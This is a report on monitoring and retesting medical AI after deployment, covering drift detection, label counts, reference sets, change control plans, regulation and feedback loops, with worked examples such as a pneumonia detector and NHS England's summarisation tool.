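With enough data, the test for a change will detect differences that do not matter. A hospital network with 40,000 X-rays in each period would probably detect a rise in the share of male patients from 50% to 51%, which is unlikely to affect a pneumonia detector. MHRA similarly concluded from the AI Airlock that manufacturers should choose alarm thresholds for their clinical importance as well as statistical properties.

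The test for harm avoids these alarms but needs more labels. Suppose sensitivity has been 90%, the hospital tolerates a fall of 5 points, and sensitivity drops to 80%. Detecting that sensitivity has fallen at all takes 69 patients with pneumonia, as calculated above. Showing that it has fallen by more than 5 points takes about 342. At two patients a day, that is nearly six months, so a hospital should investigate without waiting for that proof.

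Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change first. If there is one, staff test whether performance has suffered, then look for the patients most affected and collect labels for them. This saves labels, but checking for concept drift requires them, because it can occur without a change in the inputs. A hospital that collected labels only after an input alarm would miss the kind of drift that Lafrance and colleagues simulated, so hospitals need to label a small random sample of cases continuously. The proposal covers systems that make predictions but not those that generate text. Dolin and colleagues list two unsolved problems, which are how to manage with few labels and how to identify the affected patients. The FDA is also researching the causes of changes in performance, according to its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

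Stress tests can help find the cause of an alarm. Suppose the example hospital's detector used to flag 18% of X-rays but now flags 15%, and an output chart raises an alarm. Staff find that the detector still flags 18% of X-rays from the old scanner but only 12% from the new one, which now takes half of the X-rays. The new scanner may produce images that the detector reads less well, or its patients may be healthier.

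To find out, staff run the detector on the reference set and on the same X-rays converted to look as if they came from the new scanner. If the flagged share falls by about a third in the converted images, the new scanner's images are the likely cause. Until labels confirm this, radiologists can read all images from that scanner without relying on the detector. If the share hardly changes, staff should check which patients use the new scanner, though a flaw in the conversion could also explain the lack of change.

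Live data can also show that a stress test focused on the wrong change. TORTUS, an AI tool that writes notes from medical consultations, has a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it with hidden instructions. MHRA reports that in a virtual test, the safeguard greatly reduced the amount of content outside the tool's intended purpose. When the company ran the safeguard in the background on real consultations, it had no significant effect, because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool.

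## Who repeats the tests, when, and under which rules

Alarms and stress tests help patients only if someone has the job of running them and the authority to act on the results. For the example hospital's pneumonia detector, the manufacturer controls the software, the hospital controls the X-rays, and a regulator decides which updates need outside approval. All three could agree on a routine before the detector goes into use. NHS England has tried this kind of routine for a language model, but only with synthetic patient notes.

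### A retesting procedure

For the example hospital, the routine might go as follows:

1. Lock the reference set. Staff store the 2,000 labelled X-rays so that nobody can change an image or a label without leaving a record.
2. Log the versions. Every result, for test cases and for patients, carries the version numbers of the detector and of the software that prepares the images, along with the threshold in use.
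3. Run the set on a schedule, such as once a month, and also after every software update, scanner change or alarm.
4. Compare the result with a limit fixed beforehand, here a sensitivity of at least 85%.
5. If the result falls short, a named person restricts the detector to certain patients or scanners, goes back to an earlier version or switches it off.
6. Record the decision, and test again before returning to normal use.

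Many medical AI systems are locked, meaning they do not learn from new patients. A locked detector gives a stored X-ray the same score every month, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If it found 180 of the 200 pneumonias in a stored set in January, it will find the same 180 in June. Repeating the test on an unchanged set can therefore reveal only a change in the detector or the software around it. An identical result in June is no evidence that the detector works on June's patients, so staff have to change the cases to learn about new patients or scanners.

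The monthly run is still worthwhile because software can change without the hospital's knowledge. For example, an update to the image archive might start compressing X-rays before they reach the detector. Sensitivity might stay at 90%, but staff could still find the problem by comparing each of the 2,000 scores with last month's. Even a few differences larger than rounding error would mean that something had changed. This works only if the stored X-rays take the same route to the detector as patients' X-rays. A manufacturer that ran the set on its own computers would bypass the archive and miss the problem. With a language model, staff would have to allow for the usual variation between runs.

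Other events call for different cases:

| Event | Cases to run | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly schedule | Unchanged reference set | An unannounced change in the software |
| Software update | Unchanged set, plus cases the manufacturer has never seen | New errors in the updated version |
| New scanner | Reference X-rays converted to resemble the new scanner's, then labelled X-rays from it | Lower accuracy on the new images |
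| Different patients | Reweighted reference set | The effect of the new patient mix |
| Alarm on live data | Cases altered to imitate the change that staff found | Whether that change is harmful |

Fixing the limit beforehand prevents staff from explaining away a bad result, but the limit can be too loose to help. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes a plan for updating Eye2Gene, an AI tool in the UK's AI Airlock programme that examines eye scans for signs of inherited retinal disease. The developers proposed to allow updates as long as the accuracy of the tool's screening model stayed between 70% and 98%. The model's measured accuracy was 93%, so it could have lost 23 percentage points without breaching the lower limit. The upper limit was a check for overfitting, since a suspiciously high score can mean that a model has learned the test cases. Workshop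 participants thought the plan needed much more detail on how the developers would make decisions.

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged health systems in November 2026 to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), someone must be able to override the system for one patient, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to restart. Drills can test whether the arrangement works. At the example hospital, the head of radiology might have the power to suspend the detector, but a deputy would need the same power to respond to an alarm at 2 am on a Sunday.

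### Keeping the reference set useful

A reference set becomes outdated as scanners, patients and clinical guidelines change, and it can also fall behind changes to the product. Eye2Gene's developers expect to add more genes to the tool over time, so a fixed set would cover less and less of what the tool does. Participants at MHRA's February 2026 workshop agreed that such sets may need updating alongside the product, but noted that updating them could raise a regulatory question because it changes the agreed reference point for judging the tool.

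One way to keep results comparable is to run the old and new versions of a product on both the old and new sets. Suppose the pneumonia detector's sensitivity comes out as follows:

| | Old reference set | New reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Version 4 | 91% | 88% |

Version 4 does better than the previous version on both sets, and the new cases are harder. If the hospital had changed the set and the software at the same time, it would have compared the previous version's 90% on the old set with version 4's 88% on the new one, and wrongly concluded that the update had made the detector worse.

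Reference cases can also end up in the training data. If the hospital sends the manufacturer a year of X-rays for retraining and forgets to remove the reference cases, the next version may score well because it was trained on them. MHRA warns of this risk when manufacturers use the same data for development and independent assessment.

A subtler leak occurs when a manufacturer uses the test set to choose between versions. Suppose it trains 20 candidates, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests each on the same 200 pneumonia cases. If their errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 94% by luck. Real candidates share many of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it builds up if the manufacturer reuses the set for every update. To limit this, the hospital could keep some cases secret, tell the manufacturer only whether a version passed, and replace part of the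 set each year.

A national reference set could spare hospitals some of this work. Panakeia, whose software analyses slides of bowel cancer, proposed that it include borderline cases, patients from different demographic groups and slides from laboratories that prepare them differently. The MHRA notes that nobody has settled who would be accountable for the set. It might not replace local testing, since it would not reflect the example hospital's own scanner settings.

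For some diseases, even a well-maintained test set will lack some labels. Eye2Gene, for example, has a second model that predicts which gene causes a patient's disease. Genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of these cases, so nobody can check the model's predictions for those patients.

### NHS Safe Summarisation

NHS England's Safe Summarisation prototype uses a large language model to summarise the notes from a patient's hospital stay. It extracts word-for-word quotes from the notes and turns them into a summary, which a clinician can accept, edit or rewrite. In the AI Airlock, NHS England used the prototype to try out a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP is agreed with a regulator in advance and sets out what updates a manufacturer may make, within what limits and after which tests.

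The plan covered changes to the underlying model, its prompts (the written instructions it receives), the reference documents it can consult and the monitoring itself. For each kind of change, it specified a trigger, the evidence required and who had to sign it off. Under the plan, staff monitor how often the tool invents content, how well the notes support its statements and how complete its summaries are. According to MHRA, when an update is proposed, staff review the relevant measures from this same set, and the update cannot go ahead until those measures meet their limits. Staff can therefore compare a new version directly with the results they see in daily use.

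The team tested this by replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first listed the known differences between the models and judged which might matter. The newer model refuses fewer requests, for example, so they recommended checking how it handles notes about overdoses or self-harm. They then ran both versions on two weeks of synthetic notes, had another language model score the summaries and compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures

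D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or lower. If 30% of the old summaries and 50% of the new ones score 0.8 or lower for readability, D is at least 0.20. With 100 summaries from each version, a D above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. The test shows that the scores have changed but not whether the change matters to patients. It also ignores the fact that both versions summarised the same notes, so comparing each pair of summaries might reveal smaller changes.

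Completeness and conciseness improved, but readability got worse. The newer model seemed to include more information but present it less clearly. The team had said beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse and that they expected completeness and groundedness (how well the notes support the summary) to improve. Groundedness did not change significantly, so on a strict reading the update failed the test. NHS England concluded that people must interpret such results, and that a PCCP may be able to cover a change of model if the limits and controls are clear. Participants at MHRA's workshop were more cautious and thought that most changes of model version would fall outside a PCCP.

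Changing the prompt also affected the scores. Telling the model to write as a senior consultant made its summaries more complete, while telling it to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable. A few sentences of instruction can therefore change a product enough to justify a retest.

The scores were not always reliable. When the team ran the same notes through the summariser and the scoring model 500 times, groundedness stayed at its maximum but completeness varied widely. Nobody had yet calibrated the scoring model against clinicians either. The team therefore developed another measure of completeness. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question from the full notes and again from the summary, and software scores how closely the two answers match in meaning. A score above 0.7 indicates a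 close match, while one below 0.4 suggests missing or invented information and goes to a human. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero.

In a further test, the team added a disease unknown to the model to the notes from the last two weeks of a four-week period. The monitoring did not detect it. The summariser could often infer the disease from the surrounding text, but the disease was also unknown to the scoring model, which could therefore have missed errors. Completeness scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. Adding background information about the disease brought performance back to normal. NHS England acknowledges that it forced the drop in scores, and suggests monitoring the notes for unexpected content and giving users a quick way to report problems.

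A related project tracked how much clinicians edited the summaries before accepting them. They edited more after one change that made the model worse. A decrease in editing is harder to interpret, because the summaries may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking them carefully.

Templeman-Coleman (2026), a manager on the NHS England team, concludes in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* that monitoring and a PCCP can work together effectively. The team is more cautious in its full account in the MHRA case studies, where it calls the framework plausible but not proven in live conditions. The tests involved no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure.

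### Small changes that add up

Updates that each pass a test can still do harm together. Suppose a PCCP lets the manufacturer release any new version of the pneumonia detector whose sensitivity is no more than 2 points below the previous version's. Four updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 84%, below the hospital's minimum. To prevent this, the plan can require each version to be compared with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

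A product's average performance may stay the same while its answers to individual cases change. If each of four updates changes the answer in 3% of cases, the final version could differ from the original in up to 12%. Participants at the MHRA workshop strongly agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change. They suggested that a PCCP should define how the manufacturer tracks successive updates and when their combined effect requires a new assessment.

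The size of a technical change is also a poor guide to its importance. DeepX AI, which makes the skin-lesion tool Dermosight, explored whether a PCCP could allow clinicians to confirm fewer of the tool's outputs over time. This might require no change to the model, in which case the tool would give the same results on its reference set. But if the tool misses 10% of melanomas and clinicians catch half of those, removing the clinicians would double the share missed, from 5% to 10%. A retest must therefore include the people who use the tool if the update changes what they do.

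A manufacturer could reduce human review in stages. Suppose clinicians confirm each of a tool's outputs before use for the first 100 patients, review each output after use for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients and about 0.6% after 500. The stages would limit how many patients a common error could affect, but a rare error might first appear after clinicians had stopped checking every case.

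Workshop participants agreed that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) should not cover any change that puts the product in a higher risk class, and probably should not cover extending its use from adults to children. They also thought it should not cover a change that nobody can adequately monitor.

### Going back to an earlier version

Going back to an earlier version, known as rollback, may not be possible. If a manufacturer rents a language model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. An old version of the pneumonia detector may not accept images from the hospital's new scanner. The hospital therefore needs to know how long each version will remain available and to run the reference set on the old version before relying on it again.

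Switching the AI off may be difficult too. Suppose a tool clears 30% of a department's 8 scans an hour as normal, leaving 5.6 for radiologists to read. The hospital reduces its staffing until it can read 7 an hour. If it has to switch the tool off, radiologists must read all 8, and the backlog grows by one scan every hour. Participants at the MHRA workshop pointed out that staffing and workflows change over time, which can make returning to work without AI unrealistic. A hospital could keep extra radiologists on call, but this would reduce the savings that may have led it to buy the tool.

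The NHS England team also proposed deciding how widely to suspend a service by whether the problem affected the whole system or only some of its users, rather than by how many hospitals had reported it. A fault in the underlying model would justify a national suspension even if only one hospital had noticed it, while a fault caused by one hospital's local abbreviations would need only a local suspension.

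Rollback does not correct results the faulty version has already produced. At the example hospital, staff would need the version log to list every patient whose X-ray that version had read. Radiologists would then recheck the readings most likely to be wrong.

### Who can run the tests

A manufacturer can test a new version before any hospital receives it but may not have recent cases from each hospital. A hospital has those cases but usually cannot inspect how the product works or control when it changes. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended in September 2026 that contracts set out which risk controls each side is responsible for, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The example hospital could ask for notice of each update, a chance to run its reference set before the update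 goes live, and access to the previous version for several months.

Most of a hospital's effort would go into labelling. If two senior radiologists each spent 3 minutes per image labelling a random 100 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly X-rays, the work would take 10 hours a month. For 20 AI products with similar needs, it would take 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time radiologist works. Costs across the health service are uncertain. The MHRA has asked manufacturers and healthcare organisations what its proposed new regulations would cost them, and the National AI Commission has discussed whether healthcare providers can monitor AI at all.

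Ten hours of work would also yield only about 10 pneumonia cases a month. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 69 cases. The hospital would need around seven months to collect them, during which the detector would miss about 69 more pneumonias than before. If 50 hospitals had the same problem and each worked alone, the extra misses would total about 3,450. If they pooled their labels, they would have 69 cases in about four days, with only about 69 extra misses across all 50 hospitals. Pooling works best for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad update. A fault in one hospital's scanner could go unnoticed in the pooled average.

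An independent body could organise this pooling, but it would need access to both the products and the cases. External quality assessment of laboratories is an existing model for this. An outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. Participants in another of MHRA's workshops recommended this approach for AI that analyses tissue slides. For the pneumonia detector, an assessor could send hospitals a sealed set of X-rays to run through their installed versions. This would keep the cases hidden from the manufacturer without requiring the assessor to have the model's code.

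On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the FDA to build a surveillance system for AI-enabled devices. It will recruit hospitals across the US until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data on how their devices perform. It will publish the results on web dashboards and carry out independent, hands-on tests of selected devices in its laboratory. ECRI did not name the devices in its announcement or commit to retesting them after updates. It has separately extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

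Some hospitals already pay a company to monitor their AI. The chief executive of Newton's Tree, whose platform the FAMOS study used, says in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that the company monitors AI in live use in the NHS every day. He also says that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring, but the London mammography study described earlier found the same.

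### What the rules require

No general rule in the US, Great Britain or the EU requires anyone to repeat stress tests after a medical AI system goes on sale. The rules require manufacturers to collect and act on safety and performance data (post-market surveillance), but leave much of the method to them. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) comes closest to a duty to retest, because a manufacturer that uses one must run the tests it lists before releasing an update. But if the manufacturer never updates the product, the plan may not require any tests, even when a hospital's scanners and patients have changed.

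In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and the FDA can order further surveillance for some devices. US law also allows predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the discussion paper asks 26 questions, including some on monitoring after release and AI agents. It also asks about master files, which could let the supplier of an underlying model give the FDA confidential details for several device makers to rely on. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the paper describes ways to match the amount of monitoring to a device's risk. The discussion paper suggests periodic retesting, among other ideas, but imposes no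 duties. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not draft guidance and does not propose a change in policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

Stricter surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, with more emphasis on continuous monitoring and evidence from real use. But the MHRA says the rules are based on the assumption that changes in performance are distinct, detectable events, whereas some AI systems may change gradually. It also says manufacturers are unsure what to monitor, how often, and which signals indicate a meaningful change.

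The MHRA's 2026 draft regulations would introduce PCCPs for medical software. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, an approved body (an organisation authorised to assess medical devices) would have to approve the plan before the manufacturer made any of the changes in it. The provisions would not cover Class I devices, the lowest risk class, which manufacturers can certify themselves. NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation, the product that tested PCCPs most thoroughly in the AI Airlock, as Class I, so no approved body would have to check its plan.

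This gap already matters for tools in use. An AI tool that drafts discharge letters runs on the same NHS platform and is also a Class I device, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. By April 2026, two London trusts were using it. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs have called for more evidence that the tool is safe and properly regulated before other hospitals adopt it (*Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, Digital Health, 2026). The National Commission also concluded that some self-declared Class I products may need more oversight before release.

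The EU's medical device law already requires post-market surveillance. Its AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act requires a monitoring plan but not repeated tests on altered or simulated cases.

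### Approving sooner and monitoring more

Regulators are considering whether to accept less evidence before approval if manufacturers do more monitoring afterwards. The FDA's discussion paper raises this possibility for generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). In the UK, the National Commission recommends staged authorisation, in which new models would enter use under close supervision and tight restrictions, then receive fuller authorisation if they proved safe. The government has not yet formally responded.

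Supporters argue that some problems appear only in real use. If a fault affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests before release may also focus on the wrong risk, as happened with the safeguard in TORTUS, the AI note-taker described earlier. Delay also means that patients go without a useful tool or continue to receive care from an outdated version. The Commission argues that AI models need timely updates to stay safe, and that the current UK rules make such updates difficult.

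The main objection is that monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected patients. Finding it may also take a long time, as when a breast-screening system misses cancers. Many manufacturers and hospitals may not be ready for more monitoring, since few FDA-registered tools have a public plan for it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a UK charity that carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely. Manufacturers may also have less reason to look for faults once a product is earning money.

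Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a hospital could detect a failure and whether it could undo the harm. The case for earlier approval is stronger for a tool that drafts letters under careful review than for one that clears scans without a radiologist, because a clinician may catch an error in a letter before it reaches the patient. It is also stronger if the regulator limits the number of patients at first and lets the authorisation expire unless the manufacturer supplies the promised data. Without such a deadline, a manufacturer could benefit from the lower standard of evidence and never complete the monitoring meant to make up for it.

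## What these tests cannot detect in clinical use

The example hospital could follow its retesting routine exactly, with realistic test images and well-chosen alarms, and still miss a serious failure. The data it collects may look the same whether the pneumonia detector is working or failing. Doctors' responses to the system can also distort its measured accuracy, and some failures come from changes that nobody thought to test.

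### When the correct answer changes

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, use the same pneumonia detector. Each X-rays 1,000 patients a month, and their images do not differ in any way a computer could measure. Hospital A keeps its old definition of pneumonia. Hospital B adopts a guideline that also counts a certain faint shadow as pneumonia if a laboratory test is positive. The change adds 25 pneumonia cases a month at Hospital B, none of which the detector flags.

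| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Sensitivity on the old reference set | 90% | 90% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 125 |
| Patients with pneumonia whom the detector flags | 90 | 90 |
| Actual sensitivity | 90% | 72% |

Hospital B's detector now misses 35 patients a month instead of 10. The images and scores are the same as before, so neither an input monitor nor an output monitor would detect this concept drift. The old reference set still gives 90% at both hospitals because its labels follow the old definition. Blurring, converting or reweighting those cases would not reveal the drift either.

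Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. The accuracy of a system f on new cases is

accuracy = Σ P_new(x) × P_new(Y = f(x) | x),

summed over all possible inputs x. Unlabelled X-rays show how often each kind of image occurs, which is the first factor. The second factor is the chance that the system's answer is correct for that image, and it depends on labels the hospital does not have. Garg and colleagues showed that, for an arbitrary system, old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones determine accuracy only if they also determine P_new(Y | x) uniquely. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays makes the first factor more precise but says nothing about the second.

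If the hospital can safely assume that the change is purely a covariate shift, with no new kinds of image, or purely a label shift, it can estimate accuracy by reweighting old cases. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a third assumption, that the labels and a few input features change together.

The same unlabelled data can give different estimates of accuracy under different assumptions. Suppose a pneumonia detector used to flag 18% of X-rays, half of them correctly, and now flags 14%. If pneumonia has become rarer but sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, prevalence must have fallen from 10% to 5%, and only 32% of flags are correct. If flagged and unflagged images are each as likely to show pneumonia as before, 50% of flags are still correct. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can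 work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption but cannot confirm one.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence, estimates the error rate on new cases from the system's confidence scores. It sets a threshold so that the share of old cases scoring below it equals the system's error rate on those cases. If the system got 10% of old cases wrong, 10% of them fall below the threshold. If 15% of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 15%. On standard image and language datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It would give the same estimate for hospitals A and B because their scores are identical.

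*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) reaches a similar result under the weaker assumption that some feature of the input still predicts the label as it used to. If two features predicted the label equally well in the old data, new unlabelled cases may not show which one still does.

Hospital B could detect a fall in sensitivity by labelling some new cases. By the formula given earlier, it would need about 24 patients with pneumonia for an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 72%. It could find them by labelling about 190 randomly chosen X-rays. The radiologists would have to apply the new guideline, since labels based on the old one would again give 90%.

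Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculated how many labels a stricter guarantee needs. They studied systems that list every plausible answer when they are unsure, and required the list to include the correct answer at a set rate for each disease separately. Without new labels, a system can be sure of meeting this requirement after an unrestricted shift only by making its lists longer than necessary in some situations. With labels, their method can set a useful limit for each answer once it has at least

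m = ln(δ / 2K) ÷ ln(1 − α)

cases with that answer, where K is the number of possible answers, α is the share of cases in which the list may omit the right one, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a yes-or-no detector with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 42. With fewer than 42 pneumonia cases, the method would include "pneumonia" on every patient's list, which is safe but useless. Greater precision is expensive, because halving the permitted error in the limits takes about four times as many labels.

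A changed definition is the easier case, because people usually know about it. If Hospital B tells whoever runs the tests about the guideline and has kept the laboratory results, staff can relabel the reference set and rerun the test the same day. A new treatment is harder, because nobody can relabel past patients with the outcomes they would have had on it. If a drug halves deaths from a disease, a model that predicts death will overestimate the risk, and the hospital has to wait for outcomes in patients who receive the drug.

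### When treatment changes the outcome

New labels can also mislead if the system has influenced them. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients on a ward will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of these and 100 others. Doctors give the extra treatment to everyone it flags, which prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

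| | Without extra treatment | With treatment of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 800 | 800 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that appear correct | 44% | 22% |

The model has not changed, and 40 patients have avoided harm, but it looks much worse. If treatment prevents a share r of the deteriorations in flagged patients, apparent sensitivity is

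Se × (1 − r) / (1 − r × Se),

where Se is the true sensitivity. A perfect treatment would reduce it to zero. The figure can also improve for a bad reason. If overworked doctors began to treat flagged patients late and prevented only a quarter of the deteriorations, apparent sensitivity would rise from 67% to 75%.

The right-hand column could also come from a worse model on a ward where only 60 patients would have deteriorated and the extra treatment had no effect. The four counts alone are not enough to tell which situation occurred. A reference set collected before the model came into use avoids this distortion, but it becomes outdated as diseases and treatments change.

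With a diagnostic system, the distortion can go the other way. If doctors order a confirming scan only for patients the pneumonia detector flags, most missed cases never receive a diagnosis. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 pneumonias, and only 2 of the 10 missed patients are later diagnosed. The records will show a sensitivity of 90 out of 92, or 98%, instead of the true 90%.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined whether a hospital can monitor a model using only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not altered. Measures such as AUC would be biased in this group because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated. The researchers instead track how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the outcome. This works if treated and untreated patients with the same prediction,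 and the same other recorded characteristics where these matter, would have had the same risk without treatment, or if any difference in that risk stays constant over time.

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate if nobody treated them, but only 25% of the untreated patients do, because nurses recognise and treat the sickest. If that 5-point gap stays the same, a rise to 35% among untreated patients means the risk without treatment has also risen by 10 points, to 40%. If nurses get better at spotting the sickest patients, the gap widens and can hide part of the increase.

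When doctors trust the model too much, they also leave few untreated patients to monitor. If they treated 95% of the 180 flagged patients in the example, only 9 would remain untreated, and about 4 of those would deteriorate. Feng and colleagues used simulations to study how over-trust can delay the detection of a decline. They also applied their method to records of surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

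*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulations, clinicians saw the prediction and decided whether to arrange an early follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored the effect of those appointments was the fastest to signal a problem when the model got worse for all patients, partly because the appointments had already reduced the share of the model's alarms that were correct. In other simulations, it was among the slowest.

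The most sensitive of the adjusted methods checked whether the model's predictions had become too extreme for any of several patient groups, accounting for each patient's treatment. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. With ordinary records, though, it assumes that clinicians' decisions do not depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome, such as how frail a patient looks. It can also raise an alarm because the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

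Randomising treatment removes the need for that assumption, but it may harm patients. Suppose doctors on the ward in the earlier example randomly left a quarter of the 180 flagged patients without the extra treatment. About 20 of those 45 would deteriorate, which correctly shows that 44% of alarms identify a patient in danger. Treatment would have prevented 10 of those deteriorations. With only 45 patients, the 95% interval would still run from about 30% to 59%. A hospital could hardly justify this for a treatment known to work, though it might for one whose benefit is uncertain. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a milder form of randomisation that still favoured the recommended treatment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes, and outlines their use in monitoring.

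### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can also appear accurate because it is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital limits the treatment to patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

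Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and all of them used to receive radiotherapy. After six months, 70 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group were alive. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the larger difference between the groups makes survival easier to predict, so a hospital that monitored AUC would see an improvement even though 20 more patients had died.

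Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on what doctors did before. If they had given no one radiotherapy and then began treating patients with a good outlook, a rise would mean those patients were living longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real treatment decisions are more varied, so a hospital should not rely on the direction of the AUC to judge a new system.

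They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their decisions. The doctors either treated patients as before or changed treatment only where it made no difference. In the ward example, the model correctly put the average risk of flagged patients at 44%, and treatment reduced the observed rate to 22%. An alarm that sounds whenever calibration worsens could therefore lead a hospital to withdraw a model that is saving lives.

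Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. When the manufacturer retrains the model on these outcomes, the prediction falls to 0%. Because these patients never receive ECMO, the data would not show whether it had improved enough to save some of them.

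A prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was right even when it changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a patient who would have died anyway may die in a different way because of the prediction, for example after doctors withdraw treatment. The death then seems to confirm the prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving such outcomes less weight in training, which leaves less data to learn from. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative, since they come from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome.

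Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some doctors, wards or hospitals receive the model and others do not. Comparing how patients fare in the two groups measures the model's benefit directly, whatever happens to its apparent accuracy. Such trials can be expensive and take years, and the model may be outdated by the end. They may also be unethical if there is already good evidence that the model helps. A hospital that plans to introduce a model everywhere could do so ward by ward in random order, which allows a comparison without permanently denying anyone the model.

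Another remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, such as with or without ECMO. These models are less vulnerable to feedback because they take treatment into account, but they need either trial data or records that capture every important reason for a doctor's decision. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If apparent accuracy falls while clinicians mostly follow the advice and fewer patients deteriorate, the model may be working.

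### Failures nobody thought to simulate

Stress tests are designed around the failures that someone anticipates. TORTUS, the note-taking tool whose safeguard against hidden instructions had little effect on real consultations, also has a filter for invented content. According to MHRA's case studies, the filter reduced invented content from 2.2% to 0.3% of text segments in synthetic consultations, a cut of 86%. In real consultations, it reduced the share from 2.9% to 1.3%, a cut of 55%. The filter worked in both settings, but the synthetic test overstated how effective it was in real consultations.

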